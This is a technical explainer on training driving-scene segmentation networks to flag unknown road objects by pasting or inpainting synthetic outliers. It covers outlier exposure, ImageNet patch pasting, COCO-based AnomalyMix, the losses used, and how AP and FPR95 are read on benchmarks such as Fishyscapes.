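# Training driving perception models with pasted and inpainted synthetic outliers

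## Unknown objects in street scenes and why they are pasted into training images

Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel of an image to one class from a fixed list. In automated driving, the classes include road, sidewalk, car and person, and planning software uses the resulting map to work out where the vehicle can go. A neural network learns the task from photographs in which people have outlined everything by hand. The standard collection for street scenes is Cityscapes, which Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) introduced in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*. It has 5,000 finely labelled images from a car-mounted camera, mostly in German cities. The dataset has 30 classes, but the benchmark uses only 19 because the others were too rare.

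Those 19 are the known classes. An unknown object is anything that belongs to none of them: a mattress, a sheep, a crate that fell off a truck. (Papers also write "anomaly" or "out-of-distribution object".) The network has no output for such a thing. At each pixel it computes a score $z_c$ for every class $c$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\sum_{k=1}^{19}\exp(z_k)}$$

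The 19 probabilities add up to one whatever the pixel shows, so the mattress still gets one of the 19 known labels. Often the probabilities don't spread out over many classes, so low confidence is not a reliable warning. Zhang, Sakmann and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly-Aware Semantic Segmentation via Style-Aligned OoD Augmentation*, ran a standard Cityscapes network on photographs of real road hazards and found that it frequently labelled them "road" with very high confidence, which is the most dangerous mistake it could make. They blame the training data. Road fills a large part of most street images, which biases the network towards that label, above all for an object lying on the road. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a different error, in which a segmentation network confidently labelled a tiger as a person.

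Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a large family of piecewise linear networks almost always gives high-confidence predictions far from its training data, which partly explains the overconfidence. Along a straight line leading away from the data, such a network eventually behaves as a single linear function, so the gaps between the class scores keep growing and the softmax pushes one probability towards one. Pixel values have an upper limit, so a photograph can only be a limited distance from the training data, and the theorem explains the general tendency better than it explains overconfidence about any particular object.

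Object detectors, which draw boxes instead of labelling pixels, have the same weakness. *CODA* (2022) collected 1,500 real driving scenes with unusual objects, and standard detectors reached a mean average recall of at most 12.8% on them.

Anomaly segmentation is meant to fix this. The network, or an addition to it, scores each pixel by how likely it is to belong to an unknown object, and anything above a threshold counts as a hazard. It is hard to train a network to score objects that nobody has listed.

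### Outlier exposure

The most common answer goes back to work on whole-image classification. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed training a classifier on two streams of images at once. One stream is the ordinary labelled data, $\mathcal{D}_{in}$. The other is an auxiliary set of unrelated images, $\mathcal{D}_{out}^{OE}$, which must not overlap with the outliers in the test. Fine-tuning then minimises

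$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{in}}[-\log p_y(x)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mathcal{D}_{out}^{OE}}[H(\mathcal{U};p(x'))]$$

The left-hand term is the usual classification loss, which falls as the probability of the correct class $y$ rises. The right-hand term is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$ and the network's output. It is smallest when all classes get equal probability, so it trains the network not to favor any class on auxiliary images. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 in the vision experiments. At test time, the anomaly score is the negative of the highest class probability.

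This reduced the share of ordinary images wrongly flagged as outliers. At a threshold that catches 95% of outliers, that share fell from 34.9% to 9.5% for a classifier of the ten CIFAR-10 categories (small photographs of animals and vehicles), and from 63.5% to 28.2% for a classifier of scene photographs. The test outliers included textures and house numbers, so the network had learned more than how to recognize the auxiliary images.

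The same paper also contains the warnings that matter most for street scenes. When Hendrycks and colleagues used ordinary images distorted with noise as outliers, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before. Images from a generative network also helped little. On CIFAR-10, the false-alarm rate was 37.3% with generated outliers and 11.8% with real, diverse ones. The variety of outliers mattered more than their quantity. Average precision was 78.5% with ten outlier classes and 85.1% with thirty, and fifty added almost nothing. In the text experiments, when outliers differed too obviously from the ordinary data, the network found what the paper calls "easy-to-learn cues", shortcuts that satisfied the training objective but failed on the real task, which produced a weaker detector.

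### Why the outlier goes inside a street image

The obvious way to apply outlier exposure to segmentation is to mix street images with whole images from other sources. Most of these come from two collections, COCO and ADE20K. COCO (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014, *Microsoft COCO*) has 328,000 photographs with 2.5 million individually outlined objects of 91 types. ADE20K (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016, *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset*) has 25,000 images of everyday scenes with dense pixel labels. Both also contain known classes such as cars and people, which researchers have to filter out first.

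Tian, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes*, give two reasons against using whole auxiliary images as outliers. Such an image usually contains only outlier pixels, so the network has no familiar pixels in it to separate them from, and training becomes unstable. The image also has no street around the outlier, and retraining without that context can damage the segmentation of known classes. A further problem is that a network can distinguish a kitchen photograph from a street photograph without detecting any individual object. That ability does not help in use, when the detector has to find a few unfamiliar pixels among many familiar ones, such as a crate on an otherwise normal road.

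Real street scenes with unknown objects would be the best training data, but there are very few. For *WOD-E2E* (2025), a dataset of difficult situations from the robotaxi company Waymo, an automated search of the driving logs kept 0.1% of the miles, and human reviewers then reduced this to 0.03%. Debris on the road was one of the largest groups, but the 0.03% also includes awkward intersections and pedestrians, so the share with an unknown object is even smaller. Labelling is also slow; a finely labelled Cityscapes image took more than an hour and a half.

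The existing real datasets are also less varied than their image counts suggest. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, counted 1,203 test images in one widely used dataset but only 13 scenes and 9 types of object, because the images are frames from the same few videos. Training on such a dataset would also spoil it as a test of detecting unknown objects. Blum and colleagues point out that training a classifier to separate a known set A from a known set B doesn't show whether it can separate A from everything else.

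Researchers make their own examples of unknown objects. A pasted outlier is an object or patch copied from another image into a street image. An inpainted outlier is an object that a generative model paints into a chosen region of the street image. In both cases, labeling the pixels takes almost no extra work because the object's location is already known, and one street image can be reused to make any number of training images.

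Detectors no longer have to train on inserted objects. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) describes a detector that combines SAM 2, a general-purpose segmentation model, with a depth estimate from a single image. It uses no outlier training, and its results on five datasets were comparable to or better than those of trained methods. However, most published detectors with high scores did train on inserted objects, and it is still unclear what they learned.

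### Cues a network could learn from an inserted object

In the training images for outlier exposure, all inserted objects, and only those, are labeled "unknown". Any cue that reliably marks an object as inserted therefore predicts the label perfectly. The network can fit the labels equally well by detecting such a cue or by recognizing that the object's category is unfamiliar, and some of these cues are probably easier to learn.

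| Cue | Does a real unknown object show it? | Does a car inserted in the same way show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar category | Yes | No |
| Seam around the object | No, only an ordinary edge | Yes |
| Style unlike the rest of the image | No, one camera took everything | Yes |
| Wrong size or place | Sometimes | Yes, if the placement is as careless |
| Generator's pixel trace | No | Yes, if a generator painted it |

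The best early evidence on the seams around pasted objects comes from indoor robotics. In *Cut, Paste and Learn*, Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017) pasted cut-out photographs of household products onto indoor backgrounds, trained a detector on the resulting images and tested it on real kitchens. The detector reached a mean average precision of 65.9% with plain pasting, 68.9% with blurred borders and 58.4% with Poisson blending, which smooths edges and adjusts the lighting. The best blending scheme, at 73.7%, repeated the same scene several times with only the type of blending changed. No single kind of border then reliably accompanied the object, so the gain evidently came from making the border useless as a cue rather than from making it smoother.

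That detector also had to identify each product, and a seam doesn't help distinguish a cola can from a box of crackers. Anomaly segmentation only requires separating unknown objects from everything else, so a network could in principle get every training example right from the seam alone.

The seams left by pasting are easy to confuse with the edges of real objects. A real crate on a road has an outline, often a shadow, and a sudden change of texture where it meets the asphalt, so it is reasonable for a detector to respond to edges. But a detector that needs the particular edge left by pasting, such as one that is too sharp or has a rim of the old background, will miss the real crate. If any strong edge is enough, the detector may also mistake cars and kerbs for unknown objects.

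Style is the colour balance, contrast, noise and sharpness that a camera and its processing give an image. COCO photographs come from many sources, while Cityscapes images come from one automotive camera system. Zhang and colleagues argue that a network can use this difference to solve the training task in a way that does not carry over to the real world. In an unedited photograph, the same lens and sensor record both the unknown object, such as a crate, and the road.

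Size and placement are less clear-cut. *ClimaOoD* (2025) notes that pasted objects frequently clash with the scene's geometry, scale or lighting, and that diffusion models can also place objects badly, for instance when the region to paint is a randomly sampled box. Real objects rest on the ground and look smaller with distance, so a detector trained on a cow floating at the height of a second-floor window learns a cue it won't find on real roads. But a sofa in the middle of a lane really is out of place, so a detector that uses placement as a cue is partly right, and it is hard to say in advance how much of that cue is useful.

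The least visible cue is the statistical regularities that a diffusion model can leave in its pixels, because it computes them rather than recording them through a lens. A person would never see these regularities, but the noise experiment by Hendrycks and colleagues is a reason to take them seriously. Their classifier quickly learned a statistical pattern when the pattern was enough to solve the task.

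The right-hand column of the table suggests a direct test, the known-object control, which inserts a car (a known class) with exactly the same procedure and measures its anomaly score. If the detector flags the car, it is responding to the insertion rather than to an unfamiliar category. Without this control, the remaining evidence is performance on unedited photographs, which is harder to interpret because real test photographs often differ from the training images in camera, country, weather or light. This domain shift can lower performance even if the detector has learned to respond to unfamiliar categories.

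### The test sets

Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, compare 16 datasets in which the unknown objects are variously real, pasted or simulated. A handful of them come up again and again:

- Fishyscapes Static is pasted. Blum and colleagues put objects such as cows, sofas and aeroplanes from the Pascal VOC photo collection into Cityscapes images, with some processing to make them blend in. It has 1,000 hidden test images and 30 public ones.
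- Fishyscapes Lost and Found is real. It has 275 test images and 100 public ones from *Lost and Found* (2016), a collection of over 2,000 stereo frames with small objects on the road. The camera set-up matches that of Cityscapes, though the streets are quieter and include parking lots and industrial areas.
- RoadAnomaly is real. Lis, Nakka and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis*, gathered 60 photographs from the web showing animals, rocks, lost tyres and the like on or near roads.
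- SegmentMeIfYouCan is real and has two parts. RoadAnomaly21 extends RoadAnomaly to 100 web photographs with 26 types of object. RoadObstacle21 has 327 photographs of obstacles on the road ahead.

A high score on Fishyscapes Static is by itself weak evidence that a detector trained on pasted objects is good, because the test images also contain pasted objects. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025) excluded the benchmark from their survey *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* for this reason. They also excluded RoadAnomaly, because its camera viewpoints differ so much from those in Cityscapes.

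### How to read AP and FPR95

Papers report nearly every result on these datasets as two numbers, both based on thresholding the anomaly score. One is average precision, or AP (some papers write AuPRC), which is the area under the curve of precision against recall over all thresholds. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to an unknown object, and recall is the share of unknown pixels that the detector flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision, and a higher AP is better.

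FPR95 fixes the threshold at the point where recall reaches 95% and gives the share of known pixels that the detector wrongly flags there. Lower is better, and small values are less comfortable than they look. A Fishyscapes image measures 2048 by 1024 pixels, about 2.1 million in all. An FPR95 of 3% means roughly 63,000 wrongly flagged pixels, the area of a square 250 pixels on a side. In the public images of Fishyscapes Lost and Found, by the count of Chan and colleagues, unknown objects cover 0.23% of the pixels, or about 4,800 per image. Catching 95% of those gives some 4,600 correct pixels against 63,000 false ones, so precision at that threshold is about 7%. (This treats every other pixel as known; in practice the evaluation skips regions with no clear label.)

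AP depends heavily on how rare the unknown pixels are. A detector that assigns scores at random has an AP equal to the share of unknown pixels, which is 0.3% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, 2.5% on Fishyscapes Static and about 14% on RoadAnomaly21. An AP of 40% is therefore a much better result on some datasets than on others, so raw values should not be compared across datasets. Blum and colleagues used low softmax confidence as the anomaly score and measured an AP of 1.8% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, which is better than chance but too low to be useful in a car.

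The two metrics can also rank detectors differently. On the same photographs, Blum and colleagues got an AP of 34.3% and an FPR95 of 47.4% from a network that models uncertainty about its own class probabilities. A network with an extra output class, trained on the regions that Cityscapes leaves unlabelled, got only 10.3% AP but a better FPR95 of 22.1%. AP depends mostly on whether the pixels a detector scores highest are actually unknown objects, while FPR95 depends on the unknown pixels that are hardest to find. Both metrics count pixels, so one large animal close to the camera can outweigh dozens of distant crates. Chan and colleagues added measures that count connected regions instead, and the detectors they tested generally scored worse on them.

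## Pasting ImageNet patches at random

Pasting was introduced to anomaly segmentation to fix a detector that worked on whole images but failed on single objects. In *Discriminative out-of-distribution detection for semantic segmentation*, Bevandić, Šegvić and colleagues (2018) trained a network to separate street images from everything else, using ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, as the "everything else". They labeled every pixel of a street image as known and every pixel of an ImageNet photograph as unknown.

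The detector was tested on WildDash, a set of difficult road photographs, with some unrelated images mixed in, such as indoor scenes. Its AP was 89.2% when the known images came from Vistas, a street dataset with many different cameras, places and weather conditions. Using low softmax confidence to detect outliers gave an AP of 17.6% at best. But the same detector's AP was only 2.4% on Vistas images with fairly small animals pasted into them. In training it had only seen images that were entirely known or entirely unknown, so it could decide once per image and give every pixel the same answer.

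The choice of street images also mattered. With Cityscapes as the only source of known pixels, the network flagged 94% of the pixels in Vistas street images as unknown. It had apparently learned to tell the Cityscapes camera from all others, a shortcut that can arise without any pasting.

To fix this, a group at the University of Zagreb shrank an ImageNet patch to 5% of a street image's area and pasted it in at a random position. The group then developed the idea in two more papers. Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues (2019) combined the detector with a segmentation network in *Simultaneous Semantic Segmentation and Outlier Detection in Presence of Domain Shift*. Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues (2021) improved the training and tested the result more widely in *Dense open-set recognition based on training with noisy negative images*.

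### Two heads and two losses

The combined network uses one shared stack of convolutional layers to turn an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into a grid of $H/4$ by $W/4$ cells. Two small output modules, called heads, take this grid as input. The segmentation head gives each cell a probability for every known class, and the outlier head gives each cell a probability of being unknown. In use, the outlier head overrides the segmentation wherever its probability exceeds a threshold.

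Each head has its own loss. Let $y_{ij}$ be the correct class of the pixel at position $(i,j)$, and let $o_{ij}$ be 1 if the pixel comes from ImageNet and 0 if it comes from a street image. For a training image $\mathbf{x}$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{cls} = -\sum_{ij} [\![o_{ij}=0]\!]\,\log P(Y_{ij}=y_{ij}\mid\mathbf{x}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{od} = -\sum_{ij} \log P(O_{ij}=o_{ij}\mid\mathbf{x})$$

The double bracket is 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, so the segmentation head trains only on pixels from the driving images. The outlier head trains on both those and the ImageNet pixels. The total loss is $0.6\,\mathcal{L}_{cls} + 0.12\,\mathcal{L}_{od} + 0.4\,\mathcal{L}_{aux}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{aux}$ is an extra segmentation loss at coarser resolutions.

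In a street image with a patch in it, $o$ is simply a map of where the patch is, so insertion cues are enough to predict it. The cues are strong here, because each patch is a whole rectangle with straight sides and some of its old background. (Later work cut objects out along their outlines.)

Part of the training discourages the network from relying only on paste seams to detect outliers. It uses some ImageNet photographs without pasting them into driving scenes, labelling the region around the main object unknown and ignoring the rest. These photographs have no seams, so the network needs another feature to classify them correctly, though the general style of ImageNet photographs would be enough.

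### Noisy negatives

Bevandić and colleagues call the ImageNet patches "noisy negatives" because some of them show known classes. ImageNet has categories for cabs and streetcars, and its backgrounds are full of buildings, trees and road. The group reduced this noise in two ways rather than cleaning the data by hand. They used the 544,546 photographs that came with a bounding box, a rectangle drawn around the main object, and kept only what was inside the box. They also filled each training batch with roughly equal numbers of street and ImageNet images. Because ImageNet is far larger, the network went through the Vistas images 75 times while going through the patches five times.

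Some rough arithmetic shows why balanced batches help. About ten of the 1,000 ImageNet categories are kinds of car, so perhaps one ImageNet image in 100 shows a car as its main object, while almost every street image contains one. In a balanced batch, images that label a car as known outnumber those that label it unknown by about 100 to 1. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probability matches the actual share, so for anything that looks like a car the outlier head should settle near 1%. (The ratio in pixels is less favourable, because a car fills more of an ImageNet photograph than of a street image.)

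Known classes that are rarer on the road get less of this protection, and the network's mistakes are consistent with this. Bevandić and colleagues (2019) show a street image in which the outlier head wrongly flags trucks as outliers.

Cropping patches to the bounding box helped detection less than segmentation. AP on pasted animals rose from 46.0% with patches from whole ImageNet photographs to 46.8% with cropped patches. Segmentation accuracy (the average overlap between predicted and true regions) rose from 43.7% to 47.2%.

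Blum and colleagues objected to the whole approach, arguing that it is unrealistic to assume a large set of outliers in an open world. The 2019 paper's results partly address this objection, because its networks also flagged toy bricks, digital noise, text and the visible parts of the camera car, none of which is nominally an ImageNet category. In *Dense Open-set Recognition with Synthetic Outliers Generated by Real NVP*, Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić later trained a detector on artificial outliers from a generative model that learned alongside it.

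### Training with and without pasting

The central comparison uses WildDash validation images with animals from Pascal VOC pasted in at random, each covering at least 1% of the image. In the 2021 paper, the two-head network reached an AP of 3.5% after training on whole outlier images and 34.9% after training with pasted patches. Softmax confidence from a network with no outlier training reached 5.0%, so training on whole outlier images was slightly worse than using no outliers. The two-head networks hardly differed at recognising entire foreign images, with APs of 98.9% and 99.3%.

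The choice of loss made much less difference than the patches did. A single-head network trained to give equal class probabilities on the patches, as in outlier exposure, reached 33.8%.

The gain from 3.5% to 34.9% is large, but the test animals are also pasted, so the network may have learned to recognise pasting rather than unfamiliar objects. ImageNet also contains many animals, including more than a hundred breeds of dog, so the network had already seen dogs labelled "unknown".

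One comparison in the 2021 paper is weak evidence that the network recognises unfamiliar objects rather than the seams around pasted patches. A network with only the outlier head reached 15.0% AP, less than half that of the two-head version. Sharing features with segmentation evidently helps, and knowledge of ordinary street objects would more plausibly help a network spot an unfamiliar object than a seam.

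The best evidence is in an appendix to the 2018 paper. For three controls with known objects, Bevandić and colleagues pasted Cityscapes objects into other Cityscapes images, Vistas objects into Cityscapes images, and Vistas objects elsewhere in the same Vistas image. They also collected the few Vistas photographs with a clearly visible real animal, after removing all images with animals from the training data. The table gives AP for two versions of the 2018 detector, both with Vistas as the source of known pixels.

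| Test images | Trained on whole images | Trained with pasted patches |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted animals, at least 10% of the image | 13.1% | 87.9% |
| Pasted animals, at least 1% of the image | 2.4% | 78.6% |
| Real animals (8 photographs) | 2.4% | 25.6% |
| Cityscapes object in another Cityscapes image | 2.4% | 7.6% |
| Vistas object in a Cityscapes image | 9.1% | 34.1% |
| Vistas object moved within its own image | 3.6% | 19.7% |

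The objects cover different shares of the image from row to row, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. In the last three rows, none of the objects is unknown, so an ideal detector would do no better than chance, yet training with patches raised AP in all three. In the last row, the moved object comes from the same photograph, with the same camera and light, so only the seam, the position and perhaps the scale relative to the surroundings can distinguish it. AP still rose more than fivefold.

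The increase for Cityscapes objects in Cityscapes images is smaller, but that figure may be too low because this detector sometimes flagged ordinary parts of those images. Such false alarms reduce AP no matter how strongly the detector responds to the pasted object.

Bevandić and colleagues concluded that part of the success on pasted animals came from recognising the pasting. It was only part, because training with patches also raised AP from 2.4% to 25.6% in the row with real animals, whose photographs have no seams. Softmax confidence reached at most 6.8% there. But eight photographs are too few for a precise estimate, and the 2019 paper shows road photographs in which its two-head network failed to mark real animals accurately. Neither of the later papers repeats the known-object controls for the two-head network, so they don't show whether the new design relied less on the pasting.

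### Patch size

At first, every patch covered 5% of the street image. In a Cityscapes-sized image, that is about 105,000 pixels, more than twenty times the area that unknown objects cover in the average public Fishyscapes Lost and Found image. For the 2021 paper, the group also trained a version in which each patch covered a random share of the image between 0.1% and 10%.

The table shows AP and then FPR95 for both versions and for a combined score, explained at the end of this section. StreetHazards is a set of street scenes in which the same software renders both the streets and the unknown objects. For that test, the group trained on rendered streets with ImageNet patches pasted in.

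| Anomaly score | Lost and Found, public images | Lost and Found, hidden test | Fishyscapes Static, hidden test | StreetHazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier head, fixed patch size | 25.4 / 90.0 | 15.7 / 76.9 | 82.9 / 5.1 | 18.6 / 79.1 |
| Outlier head, varied patch size | 36.9 / 20.0 | 21.2 / 36.9 | 86.2 / 2.4 | 19.7 / 56.2 |
| Varied patch size, combined with softmax | 45.7 / 24.0 | 30.9 / 22.2 | 84.0 / 10.3 | 18.8 / 30.9 |

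On the public Lost and Found images, varying the patch size raised AP from 25.4% to 36.9% and cut FPR95 from 90.0% to 20.0%. Random scores would give an FPR95 of 95%, so the version with fixed-size patches was barely better than chance at that threshold. It gave some unknown pixels very high scores, which explains the reasonable AP, but it must have scored many others no higher than plain road.

Patch size had probably become a cue. If everything unknown in training has the same size, a network doesn't learn to flag anything much smaller. Varying the size removes that cue, much as varying the blending made the border useless as a cue in the kitchen experiments of Dwibedi and colleagues. Another possible explanation is that the network was now trained on small examples. Either way, Lost and Found photographs contain no pasted objects, so the gain must come from features that real objects have.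 The group also used the public images to validate its methods, which may have inflated the result. On the hidden test images, AP rose less, from 15.7% to 21.2%, though FPR95 still fell by half.

### The drop from Fishyscapes Static to Lost and Found

The version with varied patches reached 86.2% AP on the pasted objects in Fishyscapes Static and 21.2% on the real objects in Lost and Found. The two tests also differ in several other ways, so pasting cues may not explain the whole gap.

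The first is the share of pixels that are unknown, which is 2.5% in Static and 0.3% in Lost and Found. A detector that finds 80% of the unknown pixels in Static with a precision of 86% wrongly flags about 0.33% of the known pixels. With the same hit rate and false-alarm rate on Lost and Found, its precision would be only 42%. So rarity alone could account for a large part of the drop in AP. It cannot account for the rise in FPR95 from 2.4% on Static to 36.9% on Lost and Found, because FPR95 doesn't depend on how common unknown pixels are. The real objects were harder to find, or the real streets produced more false alarms, or both.

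Object size is one likely reason. Static has some 45,000 unknown pixels per image, roughly nine times as many as Lost and Found. Bevandić and colleagues grouped the Lost and Found objects by area and found that the outlier head did clearly better on the large ones. Its confidence in an object also grew as the camera came closer. All of these objects are real, so pasting seams can't explain the pattern.

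The coarse output makes small objects even harder to detect. The group shrank test images to a height of 768 pixels, and the network predicts one value for each 4×4 block of pixels. An object 30 pixels wide in the original photograph therefore spans fewer than six blocks, and one 10 pixels wide spans about two.

The scenery also differs. The backgrounds in Static are Cityscapes images, and this network's known images included Cityscapes training images. Lost and Found shows other kinds of places. The outlier head is sensitive to changes in the street images. In the 2019 paper, it tended to flag entire images when they were overexposed or distorted.

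Among detectors that never trained on pasted objects, the best on Static was a method from Blum and colleagues that learns how common different image features are in ordinary street images and flags rare ones. Its AP fell from 62.1% on Static to 4.3% on Lost and Found, a steeper relative drop than that of the two-head network. Such a drop is therefore not a sign that a detector trained on pasted objects, although a detector without that training can also react to a seam if seams are rare in its data. The Fishyscapes paper's network that models uncertainty about its own class probabilities did not show this drop. It scored 31.3% on Static and 34.3% on Lost and Found, and so did better on the real objects than the two-head network with or without the combined score.

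StreetHazards is a useful test because training with patches could easily have failed there. The training patches were photographs pasted into rendered streets, a very obvious style cue, while the unknown objects in the test set are rendered like everything else. Training with varied patches still gave an AP of 19.7%, against 7.3% for softmax confidence, so the network had learned more than the difference between photographs and renderings. However, its FPR95 was 56.2%, worse than the 38.1% of softmax confidence.

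The drop on Lost and Found is weak evidence for pasting cues, because rarity, size, resolution and scenery would also lower performance, and no experiment in the three papers separates these effects. The known-object controls from 2018 are much better evidence, even though they tested an earlier network.

### Edges and interiors

The analysis by object area also showed that softmax confidence did better on small objects and poorly on large ones, while the outlier head showed the opposite pattern. Bevandić and colleagues explain that softmax confidence acts as an edge detector. Where two regions meet, the probability is split among several classes, so the highest one drops. Inside a large unknown object, the network often predicts a known class with high confidence, so the middle of the object looks normal. Softmax confidence works better on small objects because they are nearly all edge,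 but it also raises false alarms on kerbs and window frames for the same reason.

The outlier head was trained on many ordinary borders labeled "known" and mostly doesn't flag them. On large objects it responds to the interior, which is evidence that it doesn't only detect seams, since a pure seam detector would mark just the outline. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the training labels cover the whole patch, and a network with enough context could learn to find the outline and fill it in. The head could also be responding to a foreign camera style, which covers the interior too. Still, the example images from 2018 suggest that the detector used there responded to more than seams. When it reacted to a pasted known object, it tended to mark the border, whereas it marked pasted animals as whole shapes.

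Because the two scores fail in different places, the group multiplied them:

$$P(\text{outlier}_{ij}\mid\mathbf{x}) = P(O_{ij}=1\mid\mathbf{x})\cdot\bigl(1-\max_c P(Y_{ij}=c\mid\mathbf{x})\bigr)$$

A pixel now needs support from both heads to get a high score. Some invented numbers show the effect:

| Pixel | Outlier head | 1 − highest class probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border between road and sidewalk | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.010 |
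| Odd-looking stretch of ordinary road | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| Small crate | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.150 |
| Middle of a large sofa, labelled "car" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.048 |

The outlier head alone can't separate the crate from the odd stretch of road, and softmax confidence alone can't separate the crate from the border. Multiplying the two scores gives the crate a much higher score than either the road or the border. On the hidden Lost and Found images, this raised AP from 21.2% to 30.9% and lowered FPR95 from 36.9% to 22.2%.

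The multiplication lowers the sofa's score from by far the highest in the table to less than a third of the crate's, because the segmentation head confidently misclassifies the sofa. On Fishyscapes Static, which has many large objects of this sort, the same multiplication raised FPR95 from 2.4% to 10.3%.

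## Pasting objects cut out of COCO and ADE20K

The Zagreb group had found that a detector trained on whole outlier photographs misses nearly all pasted animals. In *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020) also trained on whole photographs but got much better results.

They took photographs from COCO and discarded any that contained an object of a Cityscapes class, such as a person, a car or a traffic light. They also removed small images, which left 46,751. They then fine-tuned DeepLabv3+, a common segmentation network, which was already trained on Cityscapes. Fine-tuning lasted four epochs (passes through the training data), and in each epoch they mixed 297 random COCO photographs into the 2,975 Cityscapes images.

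The network got no extra output. Training used the usual classification loss on street pixels, with a weight of 0.1, and the outlier exposure loss on COCO pixels, with a weight of 0.9. The anomaly score is the entropy of the class probabilities, $-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$, which is highest when all classes are equally likely.

On the Lost and Found test photographs, this training raised AP from 46% to 76% and cut FPR95 from 35% to 9%. On the 30 public images of Fishyscapes Static, AP rose from 28% to 81%. Segmentation accuracy on Cityscapes fell only from 90% to 89%. At the threshold that gave the best final result, the network still falsely marked 8,068 regions as unknown objects in 1,203 photographs, nearly seven per photograph. A second classifier, which judged each region by features such as its size and uncertainty, removed all but 290 of these false alarms but increased the number of missed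 objects from 191 to 308.

This training involved no pasting, so the training images contained no seams, floating objects or objects at the wrong scale. The network still reached 87% AP on the hidden images of Fishyscapes Static, about the same as the Zagreb group's two-head detector, which was trained on pasted patches and reached 86.2%. A detector can therefore score well on pasted test objects without learning to detect seams. It could still have learned the difference in style between ordinary photographs and car-camera images.

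Whole photographs failed in Zagreb but worked here, and neither group tested why. The main reason is probably that the Zagreb detector learned a separate outlier output, which could take the same value across an entire image. Chan and colleagues instead briefly fine-tuned a trained network and computed the anomaly score from its class probabilities, which already varied from pixel to pixel.

### AnomalyMix

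Tian and colleagues went back to pasting, but cut each object out along its outline. They called their detector PEBAL (pixel-wise energy-biased abstention learning) and the pasting procedure AnomalyMix. It has five steps:

1. Choose COCO photographs that contain no Cityscapes class and none of the object types in the test sets. Tian and colleagues sampled 297, following Chan and colleagues.
2. Cut out the object along its labelled outline and throw away the rest of the photograph.
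3. Rescale the object. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Residual Pattern Learning for Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, who used a similar procedure, picked a factor at random from 0.1, 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.
4. Paste the object at some location in a Cityscapes image.
5. Relabel the covered pixels as a 20th class, "unknown", and leave all other labels alone.

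As a formula, with $\mathbf{m}$ equal to 1 inside the outline and 0 outside it, the new image and its labels are

$$\mathbf{x}^{new} = (1-\mathbf{m})\odot\mathbf{x}^{street}+\mathbf{m}\odot\mathbf{x}^{object},\qquad \mathbf{y}^{new} = (1-\mathbf{m})\odot\mathbf{y}^{street}+\mathbf{m}\odot\mathbf{y}^{object}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Suppose a laptop measures 200 by 150 pixels in its COCO photograph. At a factor of 0.1 it shrinks to 20 by 15, or 300 pixels, and at 0.75 it covers about 17,000.

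The first step removes most of the "noisy negatives" that the Zagreb group had to tolerate in ImageNet, and the second removes the object's original background. Tian and colleagues also chose pasting because, in their view, whole photographs make training unstable and lack street context.

Researchers quickly adopted this way of pasting. Liu and colleagues used it for their detector, RPL, and the detectors RbA and Mask2Anomaly use close variants. Researchers have since retrained all three on inpainted objects. Pasting was still common enough in 2025 for *ClimaOoD* to criticise how badly pasted objects fit their scenes.

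### What the losses ask of a pasted pixel

Each of these losses treats the pasted object only as a set of pixels labelled "unknown", regardless of the object's category or how it was added to the image. The losses differ in the output they reward at those pixels.

The entropy loss of Chan and colleagues asks for a uniform prediction:

$$\ell_{entropy} = -\frac{1}{19}\sum_{c=1}^{19}\log p_c$$

PEBAL works with the free energy, which depends on the class scores $z_c$ before the softmax:

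$$E = -\log\sum_{c=1}^{19}\exp(z_c)$$

The free energy is strongly negative when at least one class has a high score, and it rises when all the scores fall. Tian and colleagues penalise a street pixel by $\max(0, E+12)^2$ and a pasted pixel by $\max(0,-6-E)^2$, so the penalty is zero for street pixels at −12 or below and for pasted pixels at −6 or above. Liu and colleagues penalise only pasted pixels, by $\max(0,-E)$, which pushes their free energy up to zero.

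A uniform prediction does not guarantee a high free energy, because entropy measures how evenly probability is spread across the classes, while free energy depends on whether any class has a high score. With three classes, the scores (6, 6, 6) give equal probabilities and so minimize the entropy loss, but their free energy is −7.1, low enough to look like a known object. The scores (0.5, −5, −5) give one class a probability of 99%, yet their free energy is much higher, at −0.5.

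PEBAL also gives the network a 20th output for abstaining. For a street pixel whose correct class is $y$, the loss in terms of probabilities is

$$\ell_{abstain} = -\log\left(p_y+\frac{p_{20}}{a}\right),\qquad a=E^2$$

Probability placed on abstaining counts for only $1/a$ as much as probability placed on the correct class. On a familiar stretch of road, $E$ is about −12 and $a$ is 144, so abstaining counts for almost nothing. A pasted pixel has no correct known class, so the model is meant to abstain, and abstaining counts for more as the energy loss pushes $E$ towards zero. At test time, PEBAL uses only the free energy as its anomaly score.

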